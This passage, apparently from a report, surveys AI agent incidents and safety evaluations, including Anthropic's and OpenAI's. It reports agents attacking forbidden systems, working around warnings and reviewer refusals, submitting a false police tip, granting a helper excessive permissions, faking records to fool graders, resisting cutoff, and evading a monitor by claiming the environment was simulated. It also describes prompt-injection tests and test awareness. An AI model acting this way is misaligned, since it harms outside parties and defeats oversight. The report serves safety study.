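Anthropic thinks these incidents wouldn't have happened if the exercises had been properly cut off from the internet. Internet access was therefore essential, as was the ability to keep working for many hours, but memory between sessions wasn't. A static model could have written the malicious package, but a person would have had to publish it.

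Some later incidents required much less ability. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) describes a July test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form saying it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and didn't forward it, and the police learned about it only when Anthropic told them in October. In a separate case, Claude was supposed to stop before submitting forms on a government website but submitted them.

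Anthropic says most of the behavior in its October report was "persistence", by which it means working around a restriction instead of stopping, not keeping state between sessions. The false tip required only a tool that could submit a form, not memory or other agents. The same tip from a static model would have stayed in the chat window unless somebody sent it.

Developers can put a check between the model and the tool. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior in the earlier incidents. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning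 that the internet was simulated.

### Better behavior in newer models

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would go beyond its authorized scope. It took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and hid a second flag in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond the authorized target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra 0%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a higher figure for Sol, 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort, and includes several related tests:

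| Behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the forbidden system | 55.4% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get around an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions from unknown agents on a message board | 52% | 0% |

Astra is also better at hacking, so more skill doesn't necessarily lead to more unauthorized attacks. OpenAI seems to have reduced them substantially through training, without taking away the tools.

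The rate isn't zero in every situation. The UK AI Security Institute simulated difficult cybersecurity exercises in which someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident, much as in Anthropic's incidents. Astra took malicious actions against simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when the rules excluded it more explicitly. It's encouraging that clearer instructions reduced the rate this much, but people often forget to rule things out.

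All these figures are hard to interpret because models show signs of recognizing tests. In the institute's exercises, Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated. The 12% exaggerates the danger if Astra attacks only when it has correctly identified a simulation, and the 0% in OpenAI's scope test understates it if Astra behaved well because it suspected a test. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found that it mentioned being evaluated in about half of its samples at maximum effort. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

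In a test closer to normal use, OpenAI replayed 54,218 programming tasks from its own employees, with simulated tool responses. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts for serious misbehavior, or about one in 1,600, compared with 73 of Sol's. Astra still had about 57% fewer flags when OpenAI left out tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test. Written awareness therefore can't explain the improvement, but unwritten awareness might, because Astra can also do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

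Anthropic also saw progress, but less. When it rebuilt the Mythos 5 exercise as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%, always after stating that the setting was simulated.

### Agents that are always on

In one of the replayed tasks that the monitor flagged, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper to watch for failing code checks and fix them. Astra gave the helper every available permission on the connected services, turned off approval for individual actions and scheduled it. Nobody had asked for such broad access, and the helper would have run with it every hour until someone noticed.

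Customers can now buy agents that run continuously. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI launched "dots", which run on GPT-6 Astra. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, handles recurring jobs, follows up by email, text message and Slack, and can delegate work to other agents. Dots have most of the properties that worry people about agents, although the model's weights stay fixed.

OpenAI tested whether having more time made Astra behave worse. It gave the model a deadline, a clock and a way to wait, all in simulated time. Astra worked around warnings in 17.2% of runs with four minutes and 15.0% with a year. OpenAI cautions that Astra may have engaged less with the task in the one-year version. A year on a simulated clock also doesn't produce a year's worth of notes, so the test is better evidence about deadlines than about memory.

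Another test comes closer to testing memory. Each episode had a first task, five or ten related tasks in between, and a final task, all in the same persistent environment. The agent's permissions often changed between tasks without notice, and it had to infer them from records and earlier decisions. OpenAI flagged 8.6% of samples for moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, when there were five tasks in between, and 19.7% when there were ten. It found no severe violations.

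Some increase is expected, because a longer episode gives the agent more chances to make a mistake. If every task carried the same independent risk, a rate of 8.6% over seven tasks would become about 14% over twelve. The actual rate was 19.7%, so the accumulated history may have made each task riskier. The difference could also be chance. The twelve-task result improved when OpenAI set an explicit budget for reasoning. Isolating the effect of memory would require repeating the final task with the earlier history wiped.

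Dots passed 45 of 49 tests in which their permissions changed in the middle of a task, including all 17 in which the change was explicit. The four failures involved some ambiguity about what the agent was allowed to do.

OpenAI also tried to mislead the agents. In each of 100 runs, a dot received 500 simulated emails, of which 166 tried to make it reveal private information, forward mail or redirect a payment. None succeeded. In a separate test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts per scenario had an estimated 8.5% chance of using such attacks to get Astra to do something harmful, compared with 27.0% for Sol. Human testers also found weaknesses in how dots disclosed sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI tightened its rules in response but launched dots with some known vulnerabilities that it considers hard to exploit.

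The email tests put false information in messages from outsiders, which an agent has good reason to distrust. A false entry in the agent's own notes would be a harder test.

### Which routes have evidence behind them

None of these events was a catastrophe, and they don't show how common such behavior is. People investigate incidents because something went wrong, so there is no comparison group of similar agents that behaved well. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no incidents of similar or greater severity beyond the four already known. This doesn't establish a rate of one in 120 million for agents in similar conditions, because most of the agents in those transcripts probably never had both an accidental internet connection and an exercise that told them to attack something.

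Agents can clearly do harm by acting without review. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic affected real outside systems before anyone stopped them. Haiku's false tip shows that a model doesn't have to be advanced to cause this kind of harm.

The evidence on coordination is dramatic, but most of it comes from Hugging Face. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused to follow other agents' instructions, which suggests that developers can train models to resist this kind of recruitment. It is less clear whether they can do so without making agents worse at the legitimate teamwork that companies want.

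The message board is a real example of persistence, in which agents continued work that others had started. Inherited drift and the longer chains of tasks also suggest that a bad history can make later behavior worse. None of this evidence separates the effect of lasting memory from the effects of the model, the tools and a longer run. There is no real-world evidence of danger from weights that keep learning after release, because no leading lab is known to offer such a model.

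Evidence of resistance to correction is limited. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained faked records of an agent's actions. All the fakes METR found were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated grader, not people. Still, an agent that can falsify records for a grader could do the same to a human supervisor. Case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog include agents that altered records or hid a code change. Models resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's earlier tests, but those scenarios were invented, and the company reports substantial progress on them since. When Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, one agent planned to wait until the service recovered, and another told the rest that its credentials no longer worked. OpenAI reports that agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems by July 19, but METR did not investigate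 that period.

No incident described here shows an agent secretly working towards lasting control over people. That is only slightly reassuring, because Bengio and colleagues expect a weak agent with that goal to cooperate until it could win. But the agents at Hugging Face don't fit that description well, because an agent waiting for a chance to take over would have little reason to risk exposure for a better benchmark score.
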